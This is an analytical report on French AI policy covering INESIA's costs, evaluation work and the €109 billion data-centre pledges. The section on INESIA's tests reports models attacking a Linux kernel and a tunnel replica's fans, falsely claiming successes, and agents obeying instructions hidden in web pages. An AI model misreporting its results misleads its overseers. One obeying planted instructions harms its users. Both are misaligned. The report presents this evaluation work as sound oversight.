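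The programme would not replace a budget for testing either. French research programmes of this kind typically pay for doctoral students, temporary researchers and equipment, while permanent researchers stay on their employers' payrolls. Such programmes suit questions that take several years to answer, but INESIA also has to test new models as companies release them. That testing calls for permanent staff who can drop other work at short notice, and ANSSI and PEReN would still have to find them within their own job ceilings.

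France 2030 can have paid out little of the €13.5 million between the launch in late September and INESIA's conference on 7 December 2026, so the members must have produced nearly all the work they presented there with money they already had. The €13.5 million is new funding for AI evaluation, but it comes from an investment plan that the government had set up years earlier.

### Spending that outsiders can identify

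The €13.5 million is the clearest example of publicly visible spending. A few purchases should also be visible. For example, ANSSI's tender for an outside review of its AI evaluation methods should eventually lead to a contract with a price, although ANSSI may not describe it as part of INESIA.

Staff time is much harder to trace. The government reports the SGDSN's staff pay as a single amount covering ANSSI, OSIIC, Viginum and the central services, so outsiders cannot see ANSSI's wage bill or the part of it that goes to INESIA. Senators Cadic and Vallet, who follow the SGDSN every year, complained in their opinion on the 2025 bill that this made the budget hard to read.

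The SGDSN's actual spending doesn't show what INESIA costs either. Parliament voted the SGDSN about €316 million for 2024, and it spent €207 million. Most of the difference was outside ANSSI, OSIIC and Viginum, presumably because the SGDSN passes money for shared intelligence programmes to other ministries during the year. The cost of a team of a few dozen people would be too small to notice in a difference that large.

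Nobody outside the state can identify INESIA's total spending, but its members could estimate it by counting the days their staff give to INESIA and multiplying them by an average daily cost. Inria and LNE very likely record time for some projects already, because outside funders usually ask for it.

### An estimate of the annual cost

INESIA has published no staff number. The best basis for an estimate is LNE, one of its four members, which had about fifteen people working on AI evaluation in January 2024, according to the Institut Montaigne. Assuming all four members have teams of that size, INESIA would have the equivalent of 15 full-time staff if the teams spent a quarter of their time on it, 30 if they spent half, and 60 if they spent all of it. Sixty is also the most that the Institut Montaigne had asked for.

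The senators' figures allow a rough estimate of the cost per person. The 2025 bill allocated the SGDSN €91.6 million to pay 1,024 full-time equivalents, or about €89,000 each. Cadic and Vallet also report that cutting twelve posts at Viginum would save about €1 million, or about €83,000 per post. The 2026 bill implies about €98,000 per person, assuming the GIC, whose staff are paid separately, kept the same number of posts.

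Equipment, software and other running costs are in addition to pay. ANSSI's non-staff budget works out at €40,000 per post, and Viginum's at €62,000. The low case below counts only pay, at €90,000 per person. The middle case adds ANSSI's running costs, for a total of €130,000. The high case adds Viginum's running costs to the 2026 pay figure, for a total of €160,000.

The research programme is on a separate row because its link with INESIA is uncertain and its spending had barely begun by the end of 2026. The low case spreads the €13.5 million over six years, the middle case over five and the high case over four.

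| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time equivalents | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| Cost per person | €90,000 | €130,000 | €160,000 |
| **Members' work, per year** | **€1.4 million** | **€3.9 million** | **€9.6 million** |
| Inria's research programme, per year | €2.3 million | €2.7 million | €3.4 million |
| **Both together, per year** | **€3.6 million** | **€6.6 million** | **€13.0 million** |

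About €4 million a year seems a reasonable guess for the cost of the members' own work, but the true figure could easily be half or twice as much. The main unknown is the number of staff. With 30 people, the total ranges from €2.7 million at the lowest cost per person to €4.8 million at the highest. At €130,000 per person, it ranges from €2 million for 15 people to €7.8 million for 60. Most of the uncertainty would disappear if INESIA published its staff numbers in full-time equivalents.

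The high case is probably an overestimate. PEReN is a small unit that also has to help regulators with online platforms, so it seems unlikely to have fifteen people working only on INESIA. As another comparison, the state planned to give the IHEDN €6.7 million for 74 staff in 2026, although the IHEDN may have other income too.

In all three cases, the estimate leaves out the cost of the officials at the SGDSN and the DGE who steer INESIA, and of the outside national security experts who contributed to its work. It also makes no special allowance for computing. Testing a strong model as an agent can mean running it for hours on each of many tasks, and a tester may have to pay the developer for access. Public supercomputers could reduce the cost of testing models that INESIA can run itself, but not models available only through a company's own servers.

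The estimate covers the cost of INESIA's work, but closing INESIA might save the state very little, because its members would presumably employ most of these people anyway. The state does lose the other work they could be doing. ANSSI, for instance, received reports of 4,386 security events in 2024, 15% more than the year before, and the engineers it assigns to INESIA have less time to deal with them.

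## What INESIA has tested and published

INESIA held its conference on 7 December 2026, just over 22 months after its creation. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) reported that the institute published its first work that day. The article added that France was far behind the United States and China in building AI models but hoped to gain influence in AI safety.

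The main publication was the technical report on cybersecurity by ANSSI, Inria and PEReN. In its account of the conference, ANSSI describes all four of INESIA's areas of work but gives no results, and it links to only one INESIA study, the cybersecurity report.

### The cybersecurity report

The three bodies started from the observation that advanced models can analyse source code, reason about mathematical problems and carry out complex technical tasks. ANSSI mostly presents these abilities as a way for defenders to find flaws faster, although INESIA's tests concern attacks.

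*L'ANSSI a confié un tunnel routier et le noyau Linux* (Boero, 2026) describes tests involving flaws in the Linux kernel, a replica of a road tunnel and a forged signature. These match the three abilities fairly well, since the kernel is source code, digital signatures rest on mathematics, and running a tunnel's equipment is a multi-step technical task.

The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system and controls a computer's memory, hardware and running programs. Most servers and all Android phones use it, so a single flaw can expose a very large number of machines. Finding a flaw in it is much harder than solving the small, self-contained puzzles in many cybersecurity benchmarks, because it has tens of millions of lines of code that specialists have searched for decades.

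Finding a flaw is more impressive if the flaw was not already public. A known flaw may have appeared in the model's training data, so the model could simply reproduce it, but it can only find a new one by working through the code. Many real flaws are also of little use to an attacker, so a count of flaws can overstate the danger.

In the tunnel test, AI models took control of the replica's fans. Real tunnels use fans to clear exhaust fumes, and smoke if there is a fire, so an attacker who controlled the fans could endanger people. Testers can study such an attack safely on a replica, but the result is weaker evidence about real tunnels, whose operators can keep the controls off the internet, watch for intruders and switch to manual operation.

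A digital signature proves who issued a file or message and that nobody has altered it since. Computers use signatures to check, for example, whether a software update is genuine. Someone can forge a signature by breaking the mathematics behind it, which would affect every product that uses the same method, or by exploiting a mistake in how one program applies that method. Such mistakes are far more common and usually much easier to fix, so a forged signature in a test does not by itself mean that signatures in general are unsafe.

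Boero also reports that the models still reported successes they had not achieved, and concludes that they stumbled as much as they impressed. A model's own account is therefore a poor measure of what it can do, and testers have to check the outcome separately. For some of these tasks that is easy, since testers can see whether the fans respond and use a standard program to check whether a signature is valid. Checking a supposed kernel flaw takes more work, because someone has to reproduce it or read the code closely.

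False successes probably limit beginners more than experts. A skilled attacker can check a model's work and discard what fails, but a beginner may not know that an attack has failed or why. Defenders have a similar problem, since every nonexistent flaw a model reports takes up an engineer's time.

For the same reason, a low success rate does not necessarily mean the risk is low. If a model succeeds once in fifty attempts and each attempt costs a few euros, that may be enough for an attacker who can recognise the success. To judge the risk, readers need to know how often each model succeeded, how many attempts it had, and what tools and how much help the testers gave it. This information also goes out of date quickly, because developers release stronger models every few months.

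### Agents, dangerous knowledge and manipulation

INESIA has published much less on its other three areas of work.

ANSSI announces no separate study of AI agents. The cybersecurity report probably covers part of the subject, because a model that operates a tunnel's fans has to take actions and respond to what happens, as an agent does. That would also explain why ANSSI describes the two areas in the same words. But an agent can cause harm without attacking anyone, for instance by deleting the wrong files or obeying instructions hidden in a web page. An organisation that wants to use agents also needs to know about these failures, and a test of attacking skill would not measure them.

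INESIA calls its work on dangerous materials "NRBC-E", the French abbreviation for nuclear, radiological, biological, chemical and explosive risks, but the work that ANSSI describes covers only models' knowledge of biology and chemistry.

Testing a model's knowledge is a reasonable place to start because it is fairly cheap and needs no laboratory, but the answers are hard to interpret. A correct answer may already be in textbooks, and someone who has it may still lack the materials and practical skill to use it. Measuring how much further people get with a model than with a search engine would be a better way to assess the danger, but such studies need human participants and take much longer.

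INESIA also has a good reason to keep some of this work secret. Publishing detailed questions and answers could help the people the test is meant to stop, and developers could train their models on the questions, which would make the results unreliable. INESIA could still publish overall scores and a general description of the method with little risk.

INESIA's work on information manipulation examines how models treat competing accounts in public debate. This is relevant to two problems. A chatbot may repeat a foreign government's false story to someone who asks about the news, or a foreign service may use a model to write thousands of misleading posts. INESIA's measure, as ANSSI describes it, fits the first problem better, because a model could answer every question about a conflict accurately and still write propaganda when a user asks.

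A model's position is also hard to measure. Its answers can change with the wording and language of a question, so testers have to ask many versions. They must then decide what a neutral answer would be, which is fairly simple for an invented event but much harder for a political dispute. INESIA answers to the government, and publishing the questions and scoring rules would let outsiders check whether the tests treat criticism of French policy differently from foreign disinformation.

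### Joint tests with other countries

INESIA's members had been testing models with foreign institutes long before the December conference. In the multilingual exercise that was under way when INESIA began, the institutes tested two models that anyone could download, using ten languages, including French. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as privacy and crime, some designed to get around a model's safeguards. Human reviewers and an AI model then assessed the replies.

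Both the strength of the safeguards and the AI model's reliability as a judge varied by language. The judge's reliability matters to anyone who tests models on a large scale, because human reviewers are slow and expensive. A French institute that relied on an AI judge that had been tested only in English could get the wrong result without noticing.

In July 2025 the international network published another exercise, which tested agents. Singapore's institute led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the British institute led those on cybersecurity. France took part along with Japan, Australia, Canada, Kenya, South Korea and the European Commission. The participants mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, so their results are a poor basis for ranking models.

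The joint exercises gave France access to a wider range of languages and test tasks than INESIA's four member bodies could easily have produced alone. Because other institutes led the exercises, they are weaker evidence of what INESIA can do independently.

After these exercises, the network issued a statement on evaluation practice in February 2026, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which is on the SGDSN's website. Agreement on practice is useful because two institutes can get quite different scores from the same model if one gives it more time or better tools.

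### PANAME

The CNIL made PANAME with Inria, ANSSI and PEReN to check whether a model has memorised personal data. Outsiders can examine this tool more easily because anyone can download and run it.

A language model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training text word for word, including names and contact details. Lausson recalls that a very simple request once made ChatGPT release data this way. A developer can block a particular request once it becomes known, but the data may still be in the model and come out in response to another. PANAME therefore attacks the model instead of just asking it what data it contains.

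The test also matters legally, because if someone can extract personal data from a model, European data protection law may apply to the model itself and not only to the data its developer collected. A company that claims its model is anonymous therefore needs evidence, and a shared tool gives the company and the CNIL a common way to produce it. A successful attack shows that the model contains personal data, but a failed attack is less conclusive because it may have been too weak to extract the data.

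### Plans for 2027

The first of INESIA's five priorities for 2027 is stronger evaluation methods. The false successes in the December cybersecurity results are a good reason for this, since INESIA will need reliable ways to check results as tasks become longer and harder to review by hand. Inria's new research programme could help, though probably not in time for most of the 2027 tests.

INESIA also wants French specialists in adversarial methods. Both the cybersecurity tests and PANAME depend on people who can think like an attacker, and ANSSI already employs many such people for its other work. Closer links with other French evaluators could bring in more, and PANAME is already one such partnership.

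Taking up incident diagnosis would be a bigger change. INESIA has so far mostly tested models under conditions it controls, whereas an incident involves a system that someone is already using. Investigators would need logs and technical details from the company concerned. INESIA has no power of its own to demand these, so it would have to rely on the company's cooperation or on a regulator that can require them.

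The last priority is more technical cooperation with foreign institutes. INESIA could show progress by leading a joint exercise, for example on the manipulation of information, in which several countries could put the same questions to the same models in their own languages.

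## What the €109 billion consisted of and what has been built

Most of the €109 billion was for data centres, the buildings where companies train and run AI models. Developers describe a data centre's size by how much power it can draw. One gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), is about the output of a nuclear reactor.

The total combined the plans of about a dozen investors. A few had signed agreements with the French government, while others were counting their own building programmes. In his summit speech, Macron described the investments as "confirmed". Three months later, in its press kit for Choose France, an annual summit for foreign investors, the government more cautiously called the €109 billion "intentions" to invest over the coming years (France Diplomatie, 2025).

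### Who pledged what

The largest pledge came from the United Arab Emirates. France and the UAE agreed on a campus that the French presidency expected to have up to 1 GW of capacity and cost between €30 billion and €50 billion, according to Fortune's *UAE to invest billions of euros in France* (2025). SiliconANGLE's *France announces €109B investment to boost AI ecosystem* (2025) reports that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, was to provide the initial funding.

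Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm, pledged €20 billion. Managers (2025), a Tunisian business magazine, reports that the investment runs until 2030 and that €15 billion of it is for data centres. The remaining €5 billion was presumably for related infrastructure.

*FACTBOX-Details of 110 billion euros in investment pledges at France's AI summit* (Stargardter, 2025) lists several other pledges, using information from the Élysée and the companies. Fluidstack, which rents out computing power, had signed a memorandum of understanding with the French government for a supercomputer. Its first phase was to cost €10 billion and open by 2026. The list also includes Amazon, the data-centre companies Digital Realty and Equinix, the investment firm Apollo, and the French AI developer Mistral, which planned a several-billion-euro data centre south of Paris.

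SiliconANGLE also reports €10 billion from France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, and €3 billion from the French telecoms company Iliad. Macron said Orange and Thales would take part too, but SiliconANGLE gives no amounts for them.

It is less clear how Prologis, an American warehouse owner that also develops data centres, fits into the €109 billion. Managers lists it as contributing more than €5 billion. In May 2025, Prologis announced €6.4 billion for France, including almost €1 billion for warehouses, which leaves about €5.4 billion for data centres.

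| Investor | Amount | Source of capital | Purpose | Time horizon | Legal status in 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, through MGX | €30–50 billion | Emirati state investor, with partners | AI campus of up to 1 GW | First phase in 2028 | Agreement between two states | First phase at Fouju has its permits |
| Brookfield | €20 billion, of which €15 billion for data centres | Canadian investment firm | AI infrastructure | 2030 | Partnership with the government | Raised to €30 billion, with two named sites |
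| Bpifrance | €10 billion | French public bank | AI investment | Unclear | Announced plan | Shareholder in the Fouju campus |
| Fluidstack | €10 billion | Cloud company founded in London | Supercomputer | 2026 | Memorandum of understanding | Abandoned |
| Amazon | €6 billion | American company | Cloud infrastructure | 2031 | Company plan, partly from 2024 | Unclear |
| Digital Realty | Up to €6 billion | American property company | Data centres in Paris and Marseille | Unclear | Company plan | €2.3 billion under way or with a permit |
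| Prologis | About €5.4 billion | American property company | Four data centres near Paris | 2035 | Company plan | 184 MW secured by May 2025 |
| Apollo | $5 billion (€4.8 billion) | American investment firm | Energy for AI | Unclear | Initial funding | Unclear |
| Iliad | €3 billion | French telecoms company | AI investment | Unclear | Company plan | Unclear |
| Equinix | €0.6 billion | American data-centre company | Paris and Bordeaux | Unclear | Part of a €750 million plan | Unclear |
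| Mistral | Several billion euros | French AI company | Data centre south of Paris | 2025 | Company plan | Due to use up to 200 MW at Fouju |

### Counting the UAE at its lower end

Excluding Mistral, the amounts in the table add up to about €96 billion if the UAE's pledge is counted as €30 billion and about €116 billion if it is counted as €50 billion. If the government used the lower figure, Mistral, Orange, Thales and any smaller investors would have to supply the remaining €13 billion or so of the official €109 billion total. If it used the higher figure, it must have left out or reduced some of the other pledges.

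The government probably used the higher figure. Managers gives the UAE pledge as €50 billion, and several of the other amounts are ceilings, so they could easily total €7 billion less. Without Amazon's €6 billion, the published amounts add up to almost exactly €110 billion, though this may be a coincidence.

If the €109 billion does include €50 billion from the UAE, the lower figure changes the total as follows:

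€109 billion − €50 billion + €30 billion = €89 billion

The total falls by €20 billion, or 18%. That is as much as Brookfield's whole pledge, and it comes from uncertainty about the cost of one campus. The UAE's share falls from 46% to 34%. If the government had instead used the lower figure, the total could have been as high as €129 billion.

At Choose France in June 2026, the Japanese investor SoftBank pledged €45 billion and said it might invest up to €75 billion. The French government counted only the €45 billion in the summit's total (Macron, 2026). If it had counted the 2025 pledges the same way, that year's total would have been about €89 billion.

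### Earlier announcements and double counting

Some of the money had been announced before February 2025. Amazon promised more than €1.2 billion at Choose France in May 2024, as part of its €6 billion plan. France Diplomatie describes the €109 billion as additional to the €7 billion for AI and data centres announced at that summit, which is hard to reconcile with Amazon being on Stargardter's list. Either the government left Amazon out of the €109 billion, or it counted at least €1.2 billion twice. Subtracting €1.2 billion would lower the €89 billion to about €88 billion, and subtracting Amazon's whole plan would lower it to €83 billion.

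The investors' plans may also overlap. Bpifrance is a shareholder in the UAE campus, so any money it puts in could be counted in both its own €10 billion and the cost of the campus. The same could be true of Mistral, another shareholder. Fluidstack was working on a site for Mistral south of Paris, and both companies may have included it in their plans. The published figures are too rough to show how large these overlaps are.

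Adding the totals of successive summits creates a much larger overlap. Choose France 2025 produced announcements worth €40.8 billion, but France Diplomatie explains that three of them, worth €20.8 billion, made pledges from the AI summit more concrete. The figures match Brookfield's first site (€10 billion), the first phase of the UAE campus (€8.5 billion) and two Digital Realty projects (€2.3 billion). The two summits therefore produced about €129 billion in pledges together, not the €150 billion obtained by adding their totals.

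### How private the money was

Macron called all of the €109 billion private investment, which is true of most of the investors but not of the largest, MGX. Abu Dhabi set up MGX in 2024 with its state investor Mubadala as a founding partner, so opponents of the campus are right to call it a sovereign fund in their leaflet *Projet Campus IA* (2026). MGX's pledge was also part of an agreement that two heads of state had signed.

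Bpifrance is a public bank, owned jointly by the French state and the Caisse des Dépôts, another public institution. Its €10 billion is therefore public money, even if it comes from the bank's own capital and borrowing and so does not appear as spending in a ministry's budget.

The UAE and Bpifrance account for €60 billion of the €109 billion, or 55%. At the low end of the UAE's range, they account for €40 billion of €89 billion, or 45%. Roughly half of the "private" total therefore came from plans led by state-controlled investors.

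The share of state money will probably be smaller than this. The €30–50 billion is the total cost of the campus, and developers of large data centres usually borrow much of what they need, so private banks and funds could lend a large part of it. Nvidia, the American chipmaker, is also a shareholder. Macron's description is most accurate if "private" means that the money would not come from French ministries' budgets.

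Most of the capital was also foreign, as is usual in France's data centre industry. The country's largest operator, Digital Realty, has thirteen data centres around Paris and five in Marseille, according to Observatoire des multinationales' *Follow the money*. One French operator quoted there says French companies account for less than 10% of the sector's economic weight.

### From a pledge to a working data centre

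To set up a data centre, a developer has to obtain a site, permits, a grid connection, financing and chips, and put up a building. These steps overlap, and a project can fail at any of them. On the first day of the summit, *Financer les infrastructures pour une IA européenne compétitive* (Doan, Levy and Storchan, 2025) estimated that setting up a data centre in France took at least five years because of administrative procedures and waits for electricity.

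**Site.** A large campus needs flat land close to a high-voltage line, and a local council that will accept it. A state task force of the DGE, the agency Business France and the grid operator RTE looks for suitable land, and by May 2025 it had expanded Macron's list of 35 sites to 65. Ten of these suited projects above 250 MW, 22 suited projects of 50 to 250 MW, and the rest were smaller. The list is confidential, so developers tell Business France what they need and it suggests sites. The DGE, which leads the task force, also jointly steers INESIA.

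EDF, the state-owned electricity company, also offered the site of its former power station at Bouchain under a construction lease, which lets a tenant build on land it does not own.

**Permits.** A data centre developer needs a building permit and environmental authorisations, and the council may have to change its land-use plan first. Residents have a say through public consultations. An act of 26 May 2026 allows the state to classify large data centres as "projects of major national interest". The state can then change the land-use plan itself and issue the building permit with the local authority's agreement. The project may also get priority for its grid connection and an easier exemption from the rules on protected species. The government had introduced the bill about two years earlier, in April 2024.

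**Grid connection.** France produces more electricity than it uses, as Macron told investors, but a site that needs hundreds of megawatts also needs new high-voltage equipment. In May 2025 the energy regulator approved a "fast track" for sites of 400 MW to 1 GW, which connects them directly to the 400-kilovolt network by 2028 or 2029. It works in four stages:

1. The state identifies a site where land is available, the local authorities are willing and RTE has found that a fast connection is possible. It then reserves capacity there temporarily.
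2. The landowner picks a developer, who receives the reserved capacity along with the land.
3. The developer signs a contract with RTE and gives technical and financial guarantees. In return, RTE commits to supplying the power by a certain date.
4. The developer and RTE carry out their studies, obtain their permits and build at the same time.

The state reserves the power before anyone has chosen a developer, so the developer avoids the queue that a company picking an unprepared site has to join. The fast track still takes three or four years, according to Business France (2026). The government first requested it for Bosquel, Escaudain, Fouju and Montereau, and later added the port of Dunkirk. Bosquel has an initial capacity of 1,000 MW and the other four sites have 700 MW each, for a total of 3.8 GW.

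**Financing.** An investor who has made a pledge may not have the cash ready. Lenders usually want a site, a power contract and customers who have agreed to pay for computing capacity. The French state can help through Bpifrance, as it does at Fouju, and by making the earlier steps less risky. It has little influence over a developer that finds better business elsewhere.

During construction, the state mostly supervises. In France, it can also require archaeologists to examine the land before building starts, which can take months on a large site.

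**Chips.** Doan and colleagues estimate that a 1 GW data centre with Nvidia's newest chips costs $40–50 billion, close to the UAE's range of €30–50 billion for the same capacity. Brookfield planned to spend a little over €10 billion on a site that could reach 1 GW, and a later Brookfield project works out at about €7 billion per gigawatt. Brookfield's figures are lower almost certainly because they leave out the chips, which the companies renting the space would buy.

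The €109 billion therefore mixes the price of complete AI data centres with the price of buildings, power equipment and cooling. A euro from Brookfield would provide several times as much space and power as a euro from the UAE, but none of the processors. Capacity in megawatts is a better way to compare the projects, although developers tend to quote the capacity a site might one day reach.

The state has the least influence over the supply of chips. The government supports French companies that design processors, but the large campuses mostly depend on American suppliers. Nvidia's stake in the UAE campus may help that campus get chips.

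### The UAE campus at Fouju

The UAE campus has progressed further than any other very large project from the summit. At Choose France in May 2025, MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia announced that they would build it near Paris. They aimed for 1.4 GW by 2030, with a first phase of €8.5 billion in 2028. They then chose Fouju, a village of 650 people south-east of Paris, and called the project Campus IA.

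CNDP (2026), the national commission that organises public debates, describes a plan for about a dozen data centres on some 70 hectares, a training building and a connection to two 400-kilovolt lines. Residents could comment in the autumn of 2025. Brie des Rivières et Châteaux's *Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (2026), a timeline by the local group of councils, gives the later steps:

- **26 January 2026:** Campus IA and RTE signed the first fast-track connection contract in France.
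- **30 April to 30 May:** A commission held the public inquiry.
- **1 June:** Mistral became the first customer, with up to 200 MW.
- **23 July:** The authorities approved the change to Fouju's land-use plan.
- **29 July:** The prefect issued the environmental permits, including permission to operate three data centres.
- **28 August:** The developer received the building permit for the first phase.

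Campus IA went from an international agreement to a building permit in under nineteen months. If the first phase opens in early 2028 as planned, the process will have taken three years, well under the five that Doan and colleagues considered the minimum. The 2026 act can't have sped it up much, because the public inquiry was almost over when Parliament adopted the act. The prepared site and the fast track probably helped more.

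It is less clear whether construction has started. Business France described Fouju as "currently under construction" on 1 June, almost three months before the building permit, but the work on the site was then an archaeological dig. The local timeline puts the start of the first phase in September 2026, but one of its headings gives 2027–2028 for the same work. In July, Brie des Rivières et Châteaux expected the 15-hectare dig to finish in October, but the later version of the timeline has it continuing until the end of the year. Preparatory work could go ahead on the rest of the land, but most of the building will probably happen from 2027.

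The campus also has opponents. The regional environmental authority called its scale "extraordinary", according to Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*. The plans include 613 backup generators and 680 cooling systems, and a local environmental group worries about pollution from both. Around 100 people held a protest picnic in May. The mayor supports the project. He expects it to bring millions of euros a year to a village with a budget of €650,000, and says other uses of the land would have caused more traffic.

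The campus faced six legal challenges by late October, according to Blot in *Réduire l'empreinte environnementale et climatique d'un méga centre de données*. In France, a challenge to a permit does not stop work unless a judge suspends the permit. It can still delay a project, because lenders may prefer to wait for the ruling.

The eventual size of Fouju is uncertain too. The developers' target was 1.4 GW, but the environmental authority estimated the eleven planned buildings would use about 850 MW, and the fast track provides 700 MW at first. In June 2026, MGX and Bpifrance said they would soon choose a second site, at a cost of about €7.5 billion, and wanted up to 3 GW across France. The first phase and the second site together would cost €16 billion, a little over half of the UAE pledge if it is €30 billion and about a third if it is €50 billion. MGX and Bpifrance present the second site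 as an expansion, so they may not count it towards the original pledge.

### Brookfield and the data-centre companies

Brookfield is building through Data4, a French data-centre company it bought in 2023. In May 2025 it chose the E-Valley site, near Cambrai in northern France, and planned to start work there in 2026. The site would have at least 300 MW in the short term and perhaps 1 GW later. Brookfield also identified two other locations in the north, for more than 2 GW in all.

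A year later, Brookfield increased its pledge from €20 billion to €30 billion and added a site at Escaudain. Data4 plans four data centres there, totalling 700 MW and costing €5 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Data4 confirms EUR 5 bln data centre project in Hauts-de-France*. Business France divides the full €30 billion between Cambrai and Escaudain, but the amounts announced for the two sites total only a little over €15 billion. The rest may be for later phases at Cambrai or for equipment, but Brookfield has given much less detail about it.

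Digital Realty's projects were the most advanced in 2025. By May, construction had started on a €300 million data centre in Marseille, and the company had a permit for a €2 billion campus at Dugny, near Paris. Together, the two projects make up 38% of the €6 billion the company said it might invest. Neither could have been planned in the three months after the AI summit, so Digital Realty must have been working on both before it, and France would quite likely have received these investments anyway.

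Prologis had secured 184 MW in France by the same date, almost a third of its planned 584 MW. It does not expect all four of its data centres to be in service until 2035, the latest completion date given for any of the pledges.

There is little information on the progress of Amazon's cloud plan or of the pledges by Apollo, Equinix and Iliad. Amazon announced a new €400 million investment at Choose France 2026, but it was for warehouses and distribution. Some of these companies may have spent a lot since 2025, because an operator can add equipment to an existing data centre without the kind of public procedure that a new campus requires.

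### Fluidstack's withdrawal and SoftBank's arrival

Fluidstack's project was the clearest failure. Local authorities had selected the company to build a €10 billion, 1 GW data centre at Bosquel, one of the fast-track sites. In March 2026 it withdrew from that project and from the second one, which was south of Paris and linked to Mistral. It had won several larger contracts and was shifting its focus to the United States, according to The Energy Mag's *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion* (2026).

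Fluidstack's withdrawal removed €10 billion, or 9%, from the original total. The company left within fourteen months even though it had a memorandum with the government, land and a way to connect to the grid, so its pledge seems to have bound it to very little.

The authorities reopened the selection for the Bosquel site, and by June they had chosen a joint venture between SoftBank and Sesterce, with SoftBank holding the majority, as StorageNewsletter's *Choose France Summit 2026* (2026) reports. The new project has the same capacity as the old one. The state's early work on the site remained useful despite the loss of the developer, which is a good argument for preparing sites before companies commit.

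Bosquel is part of SoftBank's €45 billion plan for 3.1 GW in northern France by 2031. The other two sites are Bouchain, with 400 MW, and Dunkirk. To reach the total, Dunkirk would have to provide roughly 1.7 GW, more than twice the 700 MW that the fast track initially offers there.

*Choose France 2026* (Nachez, 2026) describes SoftBank's €45 billion as a firm contractual commitment and most of the summit's other announcements as conditional. Part of the €45 billion seems less firm than that, because EDF selected SoftBank only as the preferred bidder for Bouchain, and a final contract still has to be negotiated. Fluidstack's experience at Bosquel is another reason for caution.

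### What the 2026 summit added

Choose France 2026 produced 71 announcements worth €93 billion, more than twice the previous year's total. Reuters' *Factbox-Major investment pledges at Choose France summit* lists the main ones. SoftBank's pledge, Brookfield's extra €10 billion and the second MGX site account for €62.5 billion. The Dutch cloud company Nebius pledged more than €8 billion for 240 MW at Béthune, and the data-centre company Verne and the investment firm Ardian pledged up to €5 billion for 500 MW near Paris. The UAE's Phoenix Group spoke of investing up to €4 billion, but its first project was an 18 MW campus near Lyon costing a little over €100 million.

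These infrastructure pledges total almost €80 billion. The French government appears not to have counted Brookfield's original €20 billion again, since the larger announcements on Reuters' list add up to about €88 billion without it. The €93 billion and the €109 billion still overlap at Bosquel, where SoftBank's project replaces Fluidstack's.

Business France also reports that, of the thirteen companies that had announced data-centre plans earlier, at the AI summit and at Choose France 2025, eleven had at least one site by June 2026. This is a good rate but a weak test of a pledge worth billions, because a company with one site out of four counts the same as a company with all of them.

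Business France says in one passage that developers have secured 6 GW of electricity capacity, and in another that data-centre projects have secured 15 GW since the end of 2025. The larger figure may cover every project in the country and the smaller one only a selected group. Secured capacity is a right to draw power in the future. The 3.8 GW at the five fast-track sites is not expected before 2028.

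### How much is committed

The table shows the main projects with a named location. Only the first five follow from pledges made at the AI summit, and Escaudain depends partly on the money Brookfield added later.

| Project | Developer | Power | Investment | Last known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fouju, first phase | MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral, Nvidia | 700 MW initial connection | €8.5 billion | Building permit and grid contract |
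| Cambrai | Brookfield | 300 MW, perhaps 1,000 MW later | Over €10 billion | Work due to start in 2026 |
| Escaudain | Brookfield | 700 MW | €5 billion | Launch confirmed |
| Dugny | Digital Realty | Unclear | €2 billion | Building permit |
| Marseille | Digital Realty | Unclear | €0.3 billion | Under construction since 2025 |
| Bosquel | SoftBank, Sesterce | 1,000 MW | Part of €45 billion | Developer selected |
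| Bouchain | SoftBank | 400 MW | Part of €45 billion | Preferred bidder |
| Dunkirk | SoftBank | 700 MW initial connection | Part of €45 billion | Site announced |
| Béthune | Nebius | 240 MW | Over €8 billion | Opening due at the end of 2026 |

Fouju's first phase and Digital Realty's two projects are worth €10.8 billion, so about 10% of the €109 billion has at least reached a building permit. Including Cambrai and Escaudain, where Brookfield has chosen the land and announced a cost, raises the total to about €26 billion, or 24%. Both percentages are minimums because smaller investors may have made progress that is hard to see from outside. They also include planned spending, and most of the €8.5 billion at Fouju will go on buildings and chips that are not yet in place.

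The national accounts give a rough check on how much has been spent. Insee (2026), the French statistics office, estimates that digital investment added about 0.1 percentage points to French growth in 2025, compared with 0.7 points in the United States. In an economy of roughly €3,000 billion, 0.1 points is about €3 billion, which covers computer equipment and software as well as data centres. Little of the €109 billion can therefore have been spent in France in 2025. This is normal for projects that need two or three years of preparation, and the figures for 2027 and 2028 will be a much better test.

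Nebius, which was not among the investors named in February 2025, is converting a former Bridgestone tyre factory at Béthune into a data centre. This takes less work than developing farmland, and the site may well open before any of the very large projects from the AI summit. According to Mestayer (2026), *Nebius lève encore 250 millions d'euros pour son data center*, it should open at the end of 2026 and reach full capacity in 2027. Nebius was still raising money in October.

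## What the French state spends on AI and the share for evaluation

Spending on the national AI strategy is a better measure of what the French government spends on AI than the €109 billion, which came mostly from foreign and French investors. The government has funded the strategy since 2018, and the state auditor has checked its accounts.

The auditors distinguish between money the government has programmed (set aside in a plan), committed (formally granted to a recipient) and paid. French announcements usually give the programmed amount, which is the largest and least certain of the three.

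### The first phase, 2018 to 2022

Macron launched France's national AI strategy in March 2018, after a report by the mathematician Cédric Villani. According to the Cour des comptes' *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), the government planned to spend €1,527 million on the first phase but committed about €1,272 million, or roughly €250 million a year.

Research received almost half of this, €588 million, more than planned. Defence and security received €366 million, and public services and data €204 million. Support for the wider economy came to €114 million, less than a third of the €390 million planned. Higher education received none of the €128 million planned for it.

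These figures are approximate. The government paid for the first phase mostly by redirecting money from existing ministry budgets and investment funds, and nobody kept a full record. Officials struggled to reconstruct the accounts for the auditors, largely because they had to decide how much of each general fund counted as AI spending.

The first phase had no separate budget for evaluation. The closest equivalent was a "grand challenge" on making AI systems secure, reliable and certifiable. It funded Confiance.ai, the industry programme on trustworthy AI, and work on the safety of self-driving transport and on technical standards. The money for public services also supported RegalIA, the Inria project that helps PEReN examine online platforms.

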